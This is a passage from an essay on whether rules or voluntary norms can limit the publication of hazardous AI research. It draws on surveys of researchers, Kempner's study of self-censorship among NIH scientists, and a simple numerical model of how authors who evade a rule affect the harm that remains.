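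Under these preferences, authors could withhold some artefacts but would find it hard to withhold ideas. An author who found a cheaper training method could keep her code private, but she would have to describe the method, and the description is the hazardous part. It is also easier to support review in general than to accept a reviewer's decision to block one's own paper.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered in autumn 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. NeurIPS had not yet required impact statements, ChatGPT was three years away, and the largest companies still published much of their research.

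Two later surveys provide less direct evidence. For *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg (2025) sent questions about dual use to a mailing list of between 400 and 500 people, and 23 language generation researchers answered in October 2024. Their suggestions included requiring authors to think about dual use, having ethics boards assess research proposals, and releasing as much as possible so that others could criticise it. Two respondents saw no point in the exercise. One called it ridiculous and compared it to asking about the negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Because so few people replied, the survey shows that researchers hold these views but not how many do.

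In the other, far larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited about 99,500 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When asked for their biggest worry, 10.6% described malicious use, the most common answer. Another 9.9% mentioned other kinds of misuse, 4% alignment and control, and 3% risks to humanity's existence.

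These answers suggest that AI researchers would accept a rule against publishing tools for fraud more readily than one against publishing better training methods, though people can worry about misuse and still oppose restrictions on research. The question asked for only one worry, so researchers who named another may still take the danger to humanity seriously. Those who don't may doubt the authority of anyone who restricts their work because of that danger, and Tyler's findings suggest that they would then be less likely to obey. The sample was weighted towards universities, which along with other research organisations employed 77% of respondents, so it is weaker evidence about people who already work under company secrecy.

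In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, even alignment researchers generally disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done". The company AE Studio recruited about 125 of them through online forums. The statement is about doing the research rather than publishing it, so some who rejected it might still withhold a result. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Many of them may want limits that apply to everyone but see little use in abandoning their own projects.

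The respondents also expected their colleagues to regard progress in capabilities and progress in alignment as incompatible, but most did not. A researcher who overestimates how strict her colleagues are may withhold a result that nearly all of them would be happy for her to publish.

### Silence beyond the rule

A political dispute in the United States shows how far scientists may go to avoid trouble even when nobody has restricted them. In 2003, Republican congressman Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. He lost by two votes. A congressional staff member then sent the NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. The NIH reviewed and defended all the grants, and nobody lost funding.

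For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the scientists and later sent a survey to all 162 who had been caught up in the dispute. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from their grant applications. Some 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7% had redesigned studies to make them less sensitive. Four people had changed jobs because of the dispute, including one who left academic research.

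People who had changed their behaviour may have been keener to reply. But 17% of the 82 respondents is about 14 people, so even if no one who ignored the survey had dropped a study, about 9% of those targeted had. Kempner had no comparison group and relied on the scientists' own explanations. Some might have dropped a study anyway and later blamed politics.

More than half of respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only a third thought their own chances of NIH funding had fallen. Kempner found that respondents expected careful wording to protect them. One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." NIH staff themselves often recommended such changes. Most scientists considered the changes cosmetic, but some complained that they made the newest research harder to find in the agency's database.

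AI authors could respond to a rule against capability advances in the same way. The researcher with the cheaper training method might describe it as a way to save energy, without mentioning its effect on powerful models. Companies that train such models would probably recognize that effect immediately, but a safety researcher searching for signs of faster progress might miss the paper.

About 10% of Kempner's respondents said the dispute had strengthened their commitment to finish and publicise their research, and several called their place on the list a badge of honour. Yet these scientists also censored themselves, so an author who defies her critics in public may still choose a safer topic for her next application.

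Larger surveys suggest that scientists often hold back. Clark and colleagues cite a national survey of US faculty in which 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications, and 34% said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. Another survey, of 468 psychology professors, found that those who believed a taboo conclusion was true were more reluctant to share their view than those who thought it was false. The published debate therefore made the conclusion look less well supported than the professors privately thought it was.

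Many of the people who wrote the article worry about censorship, and the surveys mostly concern findings that might offend people rather than ones that might help somebody build a weapon. Clark and colleagues accept that caution may be reasonable when the harm is extreme, tangible and scientifically demonstrable. Still, silence about capabilities could distort debate in a similar way. If the researchers with the strongest evidence of rapid progress don't publish it, officials who rely on published papers will expect progress to be slower than it is.

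### An illustrative model of a rule that authors can evade

A simple model can show when evasion makes a rule useless. Suppose a forum or conference blocks papers that would each do the same amount of harm. A share *d* of the blocked authors publish elsewhere. Their papers reach a fraction *v* of the readers they would otherwise have had, and the attempt to suppress them multiplies that audience by *s*. If harm is proportional to the number of readers, the fraction of the original harm that remains is *d* × *v* × *s*.

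With invented values of 0.4 for *d*, 0.5 for *v* and 2 for *s*, 40% of the harm remains. A voluntary norm leaves the same amount if it persuades 60% of authors to withhold their papers and the rest publish as they would have anyway. The table keeps *d* at 0.4 and changes the other values.

| Reach elsewhere (*v*) | Attention multiplier (*s*) | Harm that remains under the rule | Authors a norm must persuade to do as well |
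|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 8% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | None |
| 0.5 | 6 | 120% | None |

In the last row, the rule does more harm than having no rule, which Clark and colleagues call "backfire". The rule helps only if *s* is less than 1 divided by *d* × *v*, which is 5 when *v* is 0.5.

A low value of *v* is realistic for instructions that appeal to casual readers. For a training method, both *v* and *s* could be close to 1, because specialists would probably find it on another site even without a scandal to alert them. A forum could therefore achieve much more by removing a recipe for a poison than by removing a training method, even if the same share of authors posted elsewhere.

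Because *s* is an average, one blocked paper that draws a very large audience can dominate it. Suppose the forum blocks 100 papers and 40 appear elsewhere. If 39 of those attract no extra attention, the average still reaches 2 when the fortieth gets 41 times its normal audience, and 6 when it gets 201 times. Moderators could handle 99 cases well and still do net harm through the hundredth, so they have good reason to act quietly and to leave a post alone if removing it would make news.

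Voluntary restraint can also attract attention, as when OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-2 helped make the model interesting to Leahy. If a norm doubled the audience of every hazardous paper that was still published, it would have to persuade 80% of authors, rather than 60%, to match the rule in the first example.

A community could use a norm and a rule together, but the benefits would overlap. Suppose a norm persuades 50 out of 100 authors to withhold their work, and a rule blocks the other 50. If 40% of those blocked published elsewhere, only 20% of the original harm would remain. But the authors who respond to persuasion are probably the ones who would have obeyed the rule anyway. In the extreme case, all 40 authors who would defy the rule are among the 50 whom the norm fails to persuade, so 40% of the harm remains, as it would under the rule alone.

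### Delay, deterrence and findings held by several people

In the model, a paper that appears elsewhere after a long dispute does as much harm as one that appears at once. Suppose a hazardous finding does harm at a steady rate for two years, until defenders have prepared for it. If the rule delays publication by six months, it also prevents a quarter of the harm that remains in the model. The 40% in the first example becomes 30%, and the 120% in the last row becomes 90%, so a rule that seemed to increase harm reduces it slightly. A delay prevents less harm if nobody uses the time to prepare.

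Rules also influence people who never submit a paper. A rule might, for example, block 100 hazardous papers and deter another 50 authors from starting similar projects. If 40% of the harm from the blocked papers still occurs, the rule prevents as much harm as 110 of the 150 papers would have done. But 300 other authors might also give up harmless projects because they are unsure what the rule covers. The rule would then be worthwhile only if the average hazardous paper would have done more than 2.7 times as much harm as the average harmless project would have done good. Papers on engineered viruses might easily meet that threshold, but papers on slightly better text generators might not.

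Kempner found that scientists dropped studies during a dispute in which no rule had changed, so researchers could well abandon harmless projects under a rule. A conference could reduce this loss by publishing examples of work it allows. It could take the examples from safe papers to avoid pointing readers to dangerous ones.

The people who decide which papers to block may also misjudge the danger. Clark and colleagues cite some evidence that people overestimate the harmful effects of research and underestimate the helpful ones. They propose tournaments in which scientists predict the harm a controversial paper will do and later compare their predictions with what happened. This would work best for published papers, because nobody can observe the harm that a successfully blocked paper would have done.

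The model also doesn't allow for several people holding the same finding. If three authors each have a 40% chance of publishing elsewhere, the chance that at least one does is 78%. With the original values of *v* and *s*, about 78% of the harm then remains on average, rather than 40%. A norm that persuades 60% of authors does no better, because any one of the three can still release the finding. Rules and norms both work best when few people hold the finding.

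Enforcement can also change how authors behave next time. Clark and colleagues describe cases of "conflict", in which suppression convinces some people that a finding is discredited and others that the censors acted illegitimately. If a badly handled case raised *d* from 0.4 to 0.6, the harm remaining in the first example would rise from 40% to 60% for every later paper. A fair procedure might lower *d* instead, although some authors would publish elsewhere regardless of how they were treated.

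The model doesn't account for formal compliance, because an author who adds a paragraph about risk and publishes everything was never blocked. In Happe and Cito's audit of papers on offensive AI agents, all 54 papers named somebody who would benefit from the work, but only four explicitly weighed the benefits against the harms and stated a decision. A rule that authors can satisfy by naming a beneficiary would have high compliance without reducing the harm.

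Conference organisers could replace some of the invented values with measurements. They know which papers they rejected on ethical grounds, and could check a year later how many had appeared elsewhere, which would give them *d*. It would help them estimate the effect of *s* if they compared the readership of those papers with that of similar papers rejected for other reasons. NeurIPS rejected only four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, so several conferences would have to pool their cases for years to get a reliable figure.
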